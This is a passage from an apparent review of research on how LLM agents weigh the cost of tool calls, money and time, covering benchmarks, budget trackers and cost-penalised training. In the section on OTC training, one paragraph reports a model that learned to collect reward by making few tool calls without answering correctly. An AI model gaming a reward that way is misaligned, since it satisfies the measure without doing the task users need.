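Zeng and colleagues think models underestimate what they know. To test this, they had models attempt each problem 1,024 times without tools, which gives a precise estimate of P₀. Qwen3-8B averaged 2.2 tool calls even on problems it solved more than 90% of the time without tools, although it averaged only 0.56 per easy problem in the earlier GSM8K comparison. On problems it almost never solved without tools, it often made no calls.

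They then trained models to prefer correct answers that used few tool calls over answers to the same problem that used many. This cut ReTool-32B's calls by 82.8% and raised its accuracy by about 3 points. But such training acts much like a penalty on calls, teaching a model to make fewer of them whether or not it gets better at judging what it knows. The results therefore don't show that the model made too many calls because it misjudged its knowledge.

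In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested four small Qwen and Llama models on 4,000 arithmetic problems. They counted a calculator as unnecessary if the model solved the problem without one in all ten attempts. This is a strict standard, since a model that succeeds 95% of the time has a 40% chance of failing at least once.

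By this standard, the models made the wrong decision about calling the calculator on 26.5% to 54.0% of problems. Qwen3-8B called it unnecessarily on 38.2% of all problems and failed to call it when needed on only 3.5%. Llama-3.1-8B called it unnecessarily on 8.4% and failed to call it when needed on 30.1%. Neglect of cost could explain Qwen's unnecessary calls but not Llama's missed ones, because an agent that ignores the cost of calls has no reason to skip a useful one.

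The researchers also trained a simple classifier to predict from a model's internal activity whether it needed the calculator. The classifier was right in most of the cases where the model decided wrongly. When the researchers used its predictions to force or block calculator calls on new problems, Qwen3-8B's wrong decisions fell from 41.6% to 9.4%. The model's internal activity therefore contains useful information that doesn't affect its choice. However, that information may reflect only how long or complicated the problem looks, rather than the model's judgment of its own ability.

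Irrelevant features of a prompt can also trigger tool calls. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, trained a model with GRPO on factual questions, which benefit from web search, and math problems, which don't. They added a meaningless label that looked like a web index to every factual question. When they put the same label on GSM8K problems, the model searched the web 40.1% of the time, compared with 0.9% without the label. Accuracy was 83.0% with the label and 84.4% without it, so the needless searches seldom reduced the model's reward. Such a habit can survive when searching carries no penalty, but it comes from a false association in the training data.

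### When heavy tool use is reasonable

Heavy tool use is not a mistake if calls cost little. In Zeng's GSM8K test, the model SimpleTIR-7B solved 89.9% of its easy problems without Python and 96.9% with it, making 1.2 calls per problem. If a correct answer is worth $1, these calls are worthwhile as long as each costs less than about 6 cents. Running a few lines of Python usually costs far less. Many of these calls would still count as unnecessary under the definition of overuse, because the model could usually solve the problems without them.

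Avoiding a tool call can also cost money. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning* (2025) finds that the strongest agents make fewer calls but write more reasoning before each one. Suppose a calculation costs one cent with Python and three cents when the agent works it out in writing. Calling Python is then the better choice even if it doesn't improve accuracy, but counting only tool calls would make the written reasoning look more efficient.

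Tool calls may cost much more in use than in training. A developer's own copy of a search tool may cost almost nothing to run, while a user pays for each search and waits for the result. Rewarding only the outcome does not train the model to treat these situations differently.

Telling a model that calls are expensive doesn't reliably correct its neglect of cost. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested six open models on tasks of three difficulty levels. With no instruction about cost, Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks. The researchers then told the models that tools were expensive and to use them sparingly. Qwen3-4B responded by giving up many useful calls, whereas an agent that weighed cost well would have dropped the least useful ones first. For each call it saved per task, its accuracy fell by 17 percentage points on easy tasks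 and 42 on hard ones.

Llama-3.3-70B handled the instruction much better, saving about a third of a call per hard task with almost no loss. The instruction didn't specify how much a call cost, so the test can't show how many calls each model should have made. It does show that telling a model about a cost is not enough, because the model also has to identify which calls improve its chances. As in Cheng's study, a simple classifier could predict fairly well which calls would help from the models' internal activity. When Sun and colleagues used its predictions to begin each response with a sentence for or against using a tool, calls fell by 38% and accuracy by only 1.7%.

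## Can agents keep track of money, tool calls and time as they work?

An agent told only that tools are expensive has to guess how much to save. Several newer tests include prices, a budget or a deadline in the task. Using less money or time is then part of the objective, but an agent may still not observe how much it uses, may mispredict it, or may know it and not act on it.

### Finding the cheapest plan

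*CostBench* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on travel-planning tasks in which every valid plan leads to the same result and only the price differs. Each task is a chain of steps, such as identifying the user's preferences, searching for hotels and filtering the results. The model can pay for each step separately or use a composite tool that does several steps in a row. A single step costs between 15 and 25 units. A composite tool costs the sum of its steps plus a random amount, which may be negative. The model sees all the prices.

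Suppose a task has three steps that cost 18, 20 and 22 separately, for a total of 60. A composite tool that does the first two steps costs 35, which brings the total to 57. Another that does the last two costs 43, which brings the total to 61. If every run of two or more consecutive steps, short of the whole task, has its own composite tool, a five-step task has 15 possible plans and an eight-step task has 127.

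The table shows how often an agent followed the cheapest plan exactly. The greedy rule always picks the tool with the lowest cost per step.

| Agent | Five steps | Eight steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.5% | 74.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.7% | 35.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 33.6% | 6.3% |
| Greedy rule | 10.8% | 3.4% |

Models that wrote out more of the possible plans did better, but every model wrote out a smaller share as the chains grew longer. The models had the prices they needed but calculated the cost of too few plans.

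However, the money wasted may be small. With five steps, the greedy rule overspent by 0.27 on average. If this is in the same units as the prices, that is about 0.3% for plans that cost around 100. Models also found the cheapest plan more often when the researchers made the composite prices more variable, which widened the price gaps between plans. Needless calls wasted more money than poor planning. DeepSeek-V3.1 overspent by 2.2 on average, but by only 0.2 without the runs that had repeated or extra calls.

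In another version of the test, prices changed partway through without notice. GPT-5's success rate fell by about 20 percentage points and was only 34.9% in the hardest setting. When agents were instead told that a tool was no longer available, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost only about 5 to 10 points, even though the cheapest plan changed more. This suggests that part of the difficulty was noticing the new prices, although the two kinds of change differ in other ways.

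### Buying only the information a task needs

Every plan in CostBench works, so the test can't show whether a model pays more when doing so would improve its chance of success. *EcoAgent-Bench* (Wu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 304 tasks that have priced tools and a stated budget. A keyword search costs 18 units, reading a document 22, a web search 70 and a deep-research agent 260. In 115 tasks, the agent needs a fact that it can find only through deep research. In 72 others, ordinary search results contain the answer. Most of the rest require a choice between a cheap model and a more expensive one. Ten tasks have a false premise, so the agent should look at the evidence and then decline to answer.

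A run counts as a success if the agent looks at the evidence, answers correctly and stays within the budget. Among models that called the priced tools directly, Claude Sonnet succeeded on 24.0% of tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro on 17.4% and GPT-5.4 on 3.9%. In a second track, the researchers ran four simple scripts that received the right answer once they reached the evidence. A script that always bought the expensive option succeeded on 76% of all tasks but on only 12% of those that called for saving, so an overall success rate can hide a policy that ignores cost.

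The third track tested four coding agents. Claude Code, Anthropic's program for running such agents, did best with Claude Opus 4.8, at 65.1%. But the researchers calculated costs in this track afterward, from running time and file changes rather than the prices the agents saw, so the result doesn't show whether the agents spent wisely.

Sonnet went over budget on 74% of the tasks that ordinary search could answer, and Gemini on 99%. Going over is easy: in the paper's example, the budget is 90 units, and one web search plus one document costs 92. GPT-5.4 more often spent too little. On the tasks that required deep research, it had budgets of 202, 370 and 644 units. The necessary steps cost about 322, so the two larger budgets were enough, but GPT-5.4 bought deep research in 0, 1 and 3 of the 115 tasks, respectively. In 64% to 79% of runs, it called no tools.

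The next table shows average spending on the 72 tasks that ordinary search could answer.

| Model | Budget of 90 | Budget of 240 | Budget of 480 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 34 | 62 | 90 |
| Claude Sonnet | 122 | 161 | 191 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 116 | 191 | 248 |

All three agents spent more when their budgets were larger, although the tasks didn't require it. Gemini bought deep research in 1.4% of tasks with the two smaller budgets and 19.4% with the largest. Wu and colleagues call this response misdirected, but their success measure doesn't reward an agent for spending less than the budget allows.

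GPT-5.4's failure to buy deep research is more clearly a mistake. It saw the price and could afford the tool, but it may have overestimated its chance of answering without it, or underestimated how much it would add. Either would be an error in estimated success (P), not cost (C). The test's records show which tool an agent chose but not why, and each model did each task only once at each budget.

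### Predicting the remaining cost

An agent that knows what resources it has used so far still has to predict how much the rest of the task will need. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this with Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 Instant and Qwen3-235B. Each model first worked without a budget on box-pushing puzzles, search questions, software fixes and a warehouse simulation. The researchers then replayed each recording turn by turn, telling the model how much it had used. At each turn, they asked it either to estimate a range for how much more it would need or to declare that it could no longer succeed within the budget. They measured tokens for the first three kinds of task, and dollars, weeks and storage space for the warehouse. Because the models made their estimates during a replay, the estimates didn't add to the resources used on the task.

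On tasks that the model went on to complete, a range that contains the actual remaining cost R scores

1 − (upper limit − lower limit) / R

with a minimum of zero. A range that misses R scores zero, and so does declaring the task impossible. Suppose a task needs another 1,000 tokens. A range of 900 to 1,200 scores 1 − 300/1,000 = 0.7. A range of 500 to 1,400 also contains the right number but scores only 0.1, because it is so wide. A range of 600 to 950 scores zero.

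Under this rule, a model can score higher by giving a narrower range that is wrong more often. Suppose its only information is that the task will take between 500 and 1,500 more tokens, with every number equally likely. If it gives that whole range, it is always right but scores 0.09 on average. Its best answer is about 963 to 1,500, which scores 0.30 on average but misses 46% of the time. A low hit rate therefore doesn't always mean the estimates are poor. A small Qwen model's ranges contained the right number 10.5% of the time before training on the puzzles and 47% of the time after.

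The direction of the errors is better evidence of a problem. In all 20 combinations of model and task, the ranges were too low more often than too high. In the example above, the best range is at the top of the possible values, so the scoring rule gives no reason to guess low.

Lin and colleagues conclude that ability and budget awareness are largely separate, because the correlation between them is only about 0.35. Opus, for example, solved more search questions than Sonnet (75.8% against 71.1%), but its ranges contained the right number less often (23.1% against 36.5%). The paper's introduction describes the 0.35 as the correlation between task success and accurate ranges, but its results section describes it as the correlation between task success and correct predictions of success. When calculated from the 15 combinations with a published success rate, these correlations are 0.44 and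 0.45. With so few points, a correlation of 0.35 has a 95% interval from about −0.2 to 0.7, which is compatible with anything from no relationship to a strong one.

The models were also slow to predict failure. In attempts that eventually failed, they still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. This fits the overconfidence seen in other tests, but some of these predictions may have been reasonable. A model with a 60% chance of success should predict success, even though it will fail in 40% of such cases.

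Stopping each attempt when the model first declared the task "impossible" would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed attempts but lowered success rates by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. The savings were largest in the warehouse and software tasks and close to zero on the search questions, where most attempts ended before any such declaration.

### Why elapsed time is harder to track

The harness can write prices and token counts into the context, and a model can count its earlier tool calls there. Time is harder to track because a language model computes each new token from the tokens before it, and those are the same whether they took a second or a minute to produce. Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, gives the example of 200 tokens of code, which might take 4 seconds on a data-center chip, 8 through an online service and 20 on a consumer chip. A model can therefore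 calculate the time from the number of tokens only if it also has its generation speed. Even then, it can't determine how long a tool ran or how long the user was away unless the context contains timestamps or the model can check a clock.

Garikaparthi asked four models to predict how long they would take on 68 short tasks, most of which took between 1 and 90 seconds. GPT-5's typical prediction was 6.1 times too long and GPT-4o's was 3.6 times too long. Two small open models tended to guess too low, and their guesses were almost unrelated to the actual times. Estimating the time after finishing a task didn't help much. GPT-4o estimated 42 seconds for tasks that had taken 8.

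To test whether models could at least tell which of two tasks would take longer, Garikaparthi chose 11 pairs in which the task labeled harder took less time. GPT-5 got only two right. A model that guessed would do this badly about 3% of the time, but with four models tested, the chance that at least one would do so by guessing is about 12%. Several pairs also differed by less than a second, so this is weak evidence that GPT-5 judges time by difficulty.

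A newer study, *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026), tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on much longer tasks, using 222 from 18 existing benchmarks. Each agent forecast how long it would take to do a task, then did it in a separate session with no time limit. The forecasts were typically off by a factor of 3.8 for Sol, 2.9 for Astra and 2.6 for Fable, and most were too long.

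Models thus tend to overestimate the time they take but underestimate the tokens they use. This may be because their training data contains far more about how long people take than about how fast language models run. The two results also come from different models and tasks, and the models in BAGEN made their estimates partway through a task, so the contrast needs a direct test.

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko also measured how much agents depend on written time cues. They asked each agent how long 23 of its own finished runs had taken. With the session still in view, Sol's estimates were typically off by a factor of 1.07. When the researchers removed timestamps and other time cues, Sol's typical error rose to a factor of 5.4, and Fable's and Astra's rose to about 2.6. Much of the increase for Sol and Astra came from short multiple-choice questions. Without those questions, the three agents'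 typical errors were factors of 1.4 to 2.0. The researchers removed the models' hidden reasoning along with the time cues, so the loss of other information may explain part of the increase.

### When the time is visible but the model doesn't use it

Elapsed time also affects whether an agent should repeat a tool call. If a user asks for a stock price again an hour later, the agent should look it up again, but it needn't recheck the radius of the Earth. For *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025), Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues wrote 1,864 conversations of this kind, each in three versions, with a short, medium or long gap before the last question. At least five people judged whether the agent should call a tool again or answer from the earlier result. The researchers kept the 3,016 cases in which people clearly agreed and compared the human judgments with the choices of 18 models.

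The score gives equal weight to cases where people wanted a new call and cases where they didn't, so random choices score 50%. Without timestamps, the best model scored just over 55%, which is unsurprising because its input is then the same in all three versions. With a timestamp on every message, no model scored above 65%. Most models called tools more often with timestamps, even when people thought a new call was unnecessary.

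Missing information was only part of the problem for these models, since stating the length of the gap directly also made little difference. Six Qwen3 models used words about time in their written reasoning in only 9% to 16% of cases. A detailed prompt with example rules helped OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini but few others, while training small open models on people's choices helped a great deal. However, the test measures agreement with human judgment and does not measure the loss from a needless tool call or an outdated answer.

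### Negotiating against a clock

Deadlines give an agent a stronger reason to watch the time. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) had two copies of a model negotiate a job offer within 240, 300 or 360 seconds. Each message used up time as if spoken at 150 words per minute, and the agents knew this rule. A typical message of 93 words therefore took 37 seconds, so at most about eight fit into 300 seconds.

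When the agents were given the time limit only at the start, GPT-5.1-chat-latest reached a deal in 4% of 300 negotiations. When every message also showed the remaining time, it reached a deal in 32%. With a limit of five to nine turns instead of a clock, it reached a deal in 98% to 100%, so it could negotiate under a limit it could count. The comparison isn't exact, because a turn limit also removes the penalty for long messages.

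A reminder in every message to act with urgency, with no numbers, led to even more deals than the countdown did, so the countdown didn't help simply by supplying missing information. In follow-up experiments, the researchers repeated the original time limit in every message or told the agents to work out the elapsed time themselves. The table shows the share of negotiations that ended in a deal. Each follow-up had its own comparison groups, and the table uses those from the self-tracking experiment.

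| Model | Limit stated once | Countdown | Told to track time itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 43% | 70% | 56% |
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | 2% | 24% | 36% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16% | 35% | 14% |

GPT-5.1-chat-latest did better with the information it already had, but only when instructed to use it. GPT-5-mini did better only when the time was tracked for it. Repeating the original limit helped the other two models slightly but did not help GPT-5-mini.

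The countdown had a statistically significant effect in only five of ten model configurations. Some of the others rarely reached a deal under any condition, so the test could not show whether they had trouble with time or with negotiating. GPT-5 and a reasoning version of Qwen3-8B spent so long reasoning before each message that they had little time left to negotiate.

### Working for a requested time

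Ofengenden and Andriushchenko also told agents to work on a task for the whole of a set period, from about a minute to 60 hours. Each agent tried every task at three requested durations, each usually four times the previous one, and could check a clock.

| Agent | Runs within 5% of the request | Typical factor by which runs missed | Increase in running time when the request was 16 times longer |
|---|---|---|---|
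| Claude Fable 5.1 | 4% | 2.9 | 1.9 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39% | 1.8 | 5.0 times |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 1.2 | 12.1 times |

Fable mostly took as long as the task needed, however long it was asked to take. The large gap between Fable and Astra remained when the researchers ran each in the other's harness. An agent with access to a clock may also check it too late. In one run, Fable was asked to take 75 seconds but reasoned for ten minutes before checking the clock, and answered after 15 minutes.

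Working for as long as the user asked wasn't necessarily a good use of time. The researchers read the records of 49 agentic runs that Astra had finished on time. Near the end, it was still making progress in 11 runs and rechecking earlier work in 24. In the other 14, it had paused itself until the time was up. For nearly two thirds of tasks, the longest request led to the same score as the shortest, and only about a quarter of scores improved. An agent that weighed the likely benefit of more work against the time required would often have stopped earlier, but the user had asked it to continue. The test therefore measures how well agents follow a time instruction, and Fable's early finishes were sometimes the more efficient choice. Each agent had only one run per task and duration.

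### Which tests can identify the source of a failure?

A researcher can test whether an agent lacks cost information by giving it that information and changing nothing else. Asking the agent to estimate the cost then shows whether it mispredicts it. To show that the agent knows the cost but doesn't act on it, the researcher has to compare its choice with its own estimate.

| Test | What the agent can see | What the test can identify |
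|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, cheapest plan | All prices | Poor planning with known prices; after a price change, it can't separate this from failing to notice |
| Wu and colleagues, priced information | Prices and budget | A wrong choice of tool, but not its cause |
| Lin and colleagues, remaining cost | Cost so far | Misprediction |
| Garikaparthi, duration of short tasks | No timing information | Misprediction, but not how much better timing information would make it |
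| Cheng and colleagues, outdated information | Messages with or without timestamps | Whether missing timestamps explain poor choices |
| Sehgal and colleagues, deadlines | Time limit, with or without a countdown | For some models, failure to use available information |
| Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, running time | A clock the agent can check | Misprediction in forecasts and dependence on time cues; the cause of missed durations stays unclear |

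The contract experiment compared agents' estimated chances of success with what they then chose, but none of these tests does the same for cost estimates. AgentTime comes closest. It tested the same agents on forecasting how long tasks take and on working for a requested time, though in separate runs. Fable made the most accurate forecasts of the three agents but was the worst at working for a requested time. Astra followed requests closely even though its forecasts were slightly worse than Fable's. Misjudging how long tasks take is therefore unlikely to be the main reason that Fable misses the requested time.

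## How can cost be built into the choice, and what goes wrong?

Developers can build cost into an agent's choice by subtracting a penalty for each unit of cost, by having the agent maximize its successes per hour, or by limiting the cost it may incur. These three methods can lead to different rankings of the same actions.

### A price, a rate or a limit

Suppose a slow method succeeds 90% of the time and takes 10 minutes, while a fast one succeeds 60% of the time and takes 4 minutes. If we subtract λ from the success rate for each minute a method takes, their utilities are 0.9 − 10λ and 0.6 − 4λ. The slow method is better if λ is below 0.05, that is, if a success is worth more than 20 minutes.

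An agent with a long queue of tasks might instead maximize its successes per hour. In the long run, this rate is the average number of successes per attempt divided by the average time per attempt, which gives 5.4 successes an hour for the slow method and 9 for the fast one. Maximizing the rate also sets the penalty per minute, λ, at 0.15, because a minute spent on one task could have produced 0.15 of a success on others. With this penalty, the fast method has a utility of 0 and the slow one has a utility of −0.6.

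The calculation assumes that the next task is ready at once and that a failure wastes only the time of the attempt. If the agent needs more than 8 minutes to set up each task, the slow method produces more successes per hour. The slow method can also be better if failures do further harm. In an hour, it produces 5.4 successes and 0.6 failures, while the fast method produces 9 successes and 6 failures. If each failure cancels out F successes, the slow method is better when 5.4 − 0.6F exceeds 9 − 6F, which happens when F is above 2/3. If each failure instead takes time to clean up, the slow method is better when the cleanup takes more than 8 minutes.

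A single task with a deadline needs a different calculation. Suppose the agent can see whether each attempt worked and can retry with an independent chance of success.

| Time limit | Best plan | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 8 minutes | Fast method, up to twice | 84% |
| 10 minutes | Slow method once | 90% |
| 12 minutes | Fast method, up to three times | 93.6% |
| 14 minutes | One attempt with each, if needed | 96% |

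The best plan changes with every two extra minutes, because it depends on which attempts fit into the limit.

*Bandits with Knapsacks* (Badanidiyuru, Kleinberg and Slivkins, 2013) analyzes agents that face several limits at once. Each action uses up one or more resources, and the run ends when any resource is gone. The agent has to learn from its trials both the rewards of each action and the resources it uses. Suppose the agent has an hour and $30, and an attempt costs $1 with the slow method and $4 with the fast one. Using only the slow method yields 5.4 successes on average. Using only the fast one yields 4.2, because the money runs out after seven attempts. Four slow attempts and five fast ones fit within both limits and yield 6.6, but an algorithm that searches for the single best action would miss this plan.

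One algorithm in that paper puts a price on each resource and raises it fastest for the resource that is on track to run out first. An agent can therefore turn a limit into prices, but the right prices depend on how much of each resource it has.

### Is one trial worth its cost?

Trying an unfamiliar action also has a cost, which the agent should weigh against what it could learn. Suppose an agent has N uses left and knows an action that succeeds half the time. It has never tried a second action and considers all success probabilities for it equally likely. Trying it once loses nothing on average, because its expected success probability is also 0.5. If the trial succeeds, the estimate rises to 2/3, and the agent gains 1/6 of a success on each of the N − 1 remaining uses. If the trial fails, the estimate falls to 1/3 and the agent goes back to the familiar action. One trial is therefore worth

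1/2 × 1/6 × (N − 1) = (N − 1)/12

of a success. If the new action has a setup fee worth half a success, trying it pays off when at least eight uses remain.

This method, one-step lookahead, assumes that the agent makes its final choice after one trial. An agent that keeps learning can drop the new action after later failures, or try it again after an early failure. These options can't make the best plan worse, so (N − 1)/12 is a lower bound on that plan's value. With ten uses left, the bound is 0.75 successes and the best plan gains 0.82. For an upper bound, suppose one trial revealed the true P. The agent would then gain P − 0.5 whenever P was above 0.5, which averages 1/8 per use. With 100 uses left, the value lies between 8.25 and 12.5 successes.

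One-step lookahead can be badly wrong if one trial can't change the agent's choice. If the familiar action succeeds 70% of the time, one success with the new action raises its estimate only to 67%, so an agent using one-step lookahead never tries it. But two successes in a row would raise the estimate to 75%. Trying the new action once, and again if that works, increases the expected number of successes when at least 16 uses remain.

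### Showing the agent its budget

Language-model agents rarely make such calculations on their own, so some methods give them more information about cost. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies web-search agents with a hard limit on calls to each tool. After every tool response, the paper's Budget Tracker adds the number of calls used and the number left to the agent's context. At the start, it also gives advice on how to search with a large or small budget.

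The table shows results for Gemini 2.5 Pro on BrowseComp, a set of hard web-search questions. The cost includes tokens and tool fees, and the last column shows cost divided by accuracy.

| Agent | Limit per tool | Accuracy | Cost per question | Cost per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without tracker | 10 | 10.3% | 5.2¢ | 50¢ |
| Without tracker | 30 | 10.5% | 8.0¢ | 76¢ |
| Without tracker | 100 | 12.6% | 9.9¢ | 79¢ |
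| With tracker | 10 | 12.8% | 6.8¢ | 53¢ |

With a limit of 10, the tracker matched the accuracy that the ordinary agent reached with a limit of 100, at about two thirds of the cost. But it spent 31% more than the ordinary agent with the same limit of 10. Which of these two is better depends on how cost is treated. The ordinary agent with a limit of 10 has the lowest cost per correct answer. If spending is weighed against the value of a correct answer, the tracker is better when a correct answer is worth more than 64 cents, because it spends 1.6 cents more per question and is 2.5 percentage points more accurate. If only the limit counts, the tracker is better whatever an answer is worth.

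The ordinary agent made only about 16 calls per question, although it could make 100 with each tool, so its main problem was stopping too early. The tracker raised accuracy by 1.0 to 2.6 points across three models and three sets of questions. Its note also includes an instruction to make the best use of resources, which may explain part of the gain.

BATS, a larger system from the same researchers, adds a planning step and checks each proposed answer. It keeps starting new attempts until it has used up a tool's budget. With a limit of 100 calls per tool, it scored 24.6% on BrowseComp. When it stopped at the first answer that passed its check, it scored 18.7%, so about half of its gain over the ordinary agent came from using up the budget.

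Li, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Spend Less, Reason Better*, object that BATS relies on the model to regulate its own spending. In their method, the model scores each partial line of search, and a program picks one to extend with probability proportional to its score raised to the power 1/r, where r is the fraction of the budget left. The program therefore explores early and becomes almost greedy near the end. With two lines scored 0.6 and 0.4, it picks the better one 60% of the time with a full budget, 69% with half left and 98% with a tenth left. Li and colleagues report that this method beat running many attempts in parallel, even when the parallel attempts had four times the budget. The method still depends on the model's scores, and any error in them has a larger effect on the choice as the budget runs down.

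### When agents know the prices and still overspend

*Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) added prices and a strict spending limit to StableToolBench, a test of tool use. Agents received an update on their budget after every call, but strong models still often exceeded the limit because they repeated failing calls and explored without results. More advanced reasoning models stayed within the limit more often, but were so cautious that they solved far fewer tasks than the budget allowed.

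Their method, INTENT, checks each proposed call before the agent makes it. A model trained to imitate tool responses simulates the rest of the agent's plan as if every call worked. INTENT then divides each call's price by its chance of success, as in Belavkin's time per success, to estimate the cost of repeating the call until it works. Suppose a plan has three calls that cost $2, $5 and $3, with success chances of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.75. The prices add up to $10, but the expected cost is about $13.56. If the agent has $12 left, INTENT blocks the first call, and the agent has to find another plan.

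A plan can fail even if its expected cost fits the budget. If a $5 call works half the time and the agent has $10, the expected cost is $10, but there is a 25% chance that both attempts fail. Developers can make INTENT more cautious by multiplying its cost estimates by a safety factor. The estimates also assume every retry has the same chance of success, so they are too high if the agent learns from a failed query and too low if the service is down.

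INTENT accepts any plan that fits the budget, so it keeps spending within the limit but does nothing to reduce it further.

### Supplying the chances of success

*Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) estimates success probabilities separately and puts them in the prompt along with the costs. The paper's simplest test is a puzzle with three boxes, one of which contains a prize. The agent can check a box or commit to one, and each check multiplies the final reward by γ, a number between 0 and 1.

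Qwen3-8B, a small model, followed the optimal policy in 23% of 100 puzzles when it didn't have the probabilities and in 94% when it did. Its average reward rose from 0.476 to 0.625, close to the optimal policy's 0.649. The 23% figure isn't a fair measure of reasoning, because no agent can reliably choose well without the probabilities. Even with the probabilities, the model followed the optimal policy in only 20% of puzzles when the researchers switched off its written reasoning.

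According to the paper, the optimal rule is to commit to a box when its probability exceeds γ, and otherwise to check the likeliest box. This rule is optimal for two boxes but not always for three. With probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and a γ of 0.6, an agent following the rule checks first and earns 0.48 on average, but it would earn 0.50 by committing at once.

The model could answer each of 1,000 factual questions directly or retrieve a document first, which multiplied its reward by γ. It should retrieve if γ times its chance of answering correctly with the document exceeds its chance without it. For example, if the document raises the chance to 0.58 and γ is 0.5, the model should retrieve when its chance without the document is below 0.29. The model's stated confidence was far too inaccurate for this comparison, with a calibration error of 0.62. A correction fitted to other questions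 reduced the error to 0.03.

The improvement in decisions was small. Never retrieving earned an average reward of 0.226, and always retrieving earned 0.213. A model given the cost but only its own estimate of its chances of success earned 0.283, and adding the corrected estimates raised this to 0.293. *To Call or Not to Call* (Wu, 2026) used small predictors like those in Cheng's and Sun's studies and also improved the decisions of most of the open models tested.

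### Learning where to stop

A harness also has to decide how many tools to offer the agent. Another tool may complete the set that a task needs, but it also adds cost, takes up context and may expose private data. In *Scores Are Not Decisions*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) start from a list of tools ranked by relevance and ask where to cut it off. When only the next tool is in question, the harness should add it if

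expected increase in value / cost of the tool ≥ λ

An agent can't make this decision from relevance scores alone when costs differ. Suppose one tool adds 0.6 to the value of the task and costs 10, while another adds 0.5 and costs 2. At λ = 0.1, only the second is worth adding, because the first adds 0.06 per unit of cost. But any cutoff on value alone that includes the second tool also includes the first.

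This rule looks only one tool ahead, so like one-step lookahead, it can stop too early. If a task needs both a calendar and an email tool, neither adds any value alone. Feng and colleagues therefore train a classifier on past tasks whose necessary tools are known. At each point in the list, they compare the payoff from stopping with the best payoff from any longer list. Errors that lose more payoff count more in training.

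In a test on 1,343 tasks, the classifier had a clear advantage at a λ of 0.20 over a simpler rule with a tuned cutoff for score divided by cost. At a λ of 0.12, the simpler rule was competitive. In a live test on retail customer service, the classifier offered the agent an average of 4.4 lookup tools instead of 7, and task success was about the same.

### Training with a price

Developers can also put the price into the training reward. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *OTC*, multiply the reward for a correct answer by a factor that falls with extra tool calls. Let m be the number of calls in an attempt and n the fewest calls in any correct attempt at that question so far. If n is above zero, the factor is

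sin(πm / (m + n))

This factor equals 1 when m = n. With n = 2, it is 0.87 for four calls and 0.71 for six. Once the model has answered the question correctly without any calls, the factor becomes cos(πm / (2m + c)), where c is the maximum number of calls. With c = 4, it is 0.87 for one call and 0.50 for four.

Wang and colleagues also tried adding the factor to the reward instead of multiplying the reward by it. The model then learned to earn reward by making few calls, without answering correctly. The bonus for making few calls could be as large as the reward for a correct answer, so adding it penalized calls very heavily. Multiplying prevents this problem because a wrong answer earns no reward, however few calls the model makes. But it also leaves calls in failed attempts unpenalized, so the model has no reason to give up on a task that isn't worth the calls it would take.

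On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's searches fell from 3.7 to 1.0 per question, and its accuracy fell from 38.0% to 36.6%. On Bamboogle, a similar set that the researchers had not used in training, accuracy fell from 37.5% to 25.0%. Both comparisons also change the training algorithm from PPO to GRPO. When Wang and colleagues used PPO throughout, the 7B model kept its accuracy on both sets, while a 3B model fell from 40.3% to 35.5% on a set of simpler factual questions. They also changed the prompt to tell the models to search only when necessary, so the penalty may not explain the whole drop in searches.

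Wang and colleagues measure efficiency by tool productivity, the number of correct answers divided by the number of tool calls. In a preliminary test on the 2024 AIME, productivity more than doubled while accuracy fell from 26.7% to 20.0%. Like successes per hour, this measure suits an agent that can make up for a lost answer by solving another task, but it is less suitable when a user needs an answer to one particular question.

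Other groups got mixed results with OTC's method. *ToolSciVer* (2026), which trains models to check scientific claims, reports that adding OTC's efficiency term raised accuracy by 4 to 5 points and cut calls from 1.05 to 0.74 per claim. In *AdaTIR*'s comparison, OTC lowered accuracy by as much as 14.2%. Ye, Yao and colleagues (2026) found in *CARE-PO* that OTC halved a 27-billion-parameter model's calls on GAIA, a test that requires several tools, without lowering its success rate. But on 2Wiki, a set of mostly two-step questions, the success rate fell from about 80% to 67%.

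### Charging less on hard tasks

In *Learning When Not to Act*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) charge for extra calls mainly on questions the model can already answer. For every question, at least 2 of 16 rollouts must work without tools, which gives the model direct evidence of how well it does alone. If d is the share of rollouts that fail, each rollout's reward is multiplied by

d + (1 − d)ε

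where ε is 1 for the fewest calls and falls toward zero with extra ones. Suppose extra calls lower ε to 0.5. If only 1 of the 16 rollouts succeeds, a correct answer with those calls still keeps 97% of its reward, but if 15 succeed, it keeps only 53%.

Compared with GRPO, the method raised a 7B Qwen model's average score on search questions from 46.8 to 51.6 and cut its calls from 2.87 to 2.08. On math, accuracy rose from 60.2% to 63.5%, but calls barely changed, from 0.96 to 0.99. The trained model still used about one call per problem on GSM8K, even though the original model solved 90.2% of those problems without tools. So it learned to search less often but didn't learn when it could skip Python. The method also changes how much individual tokens count in training, so the higher scores may not come from the penalty.

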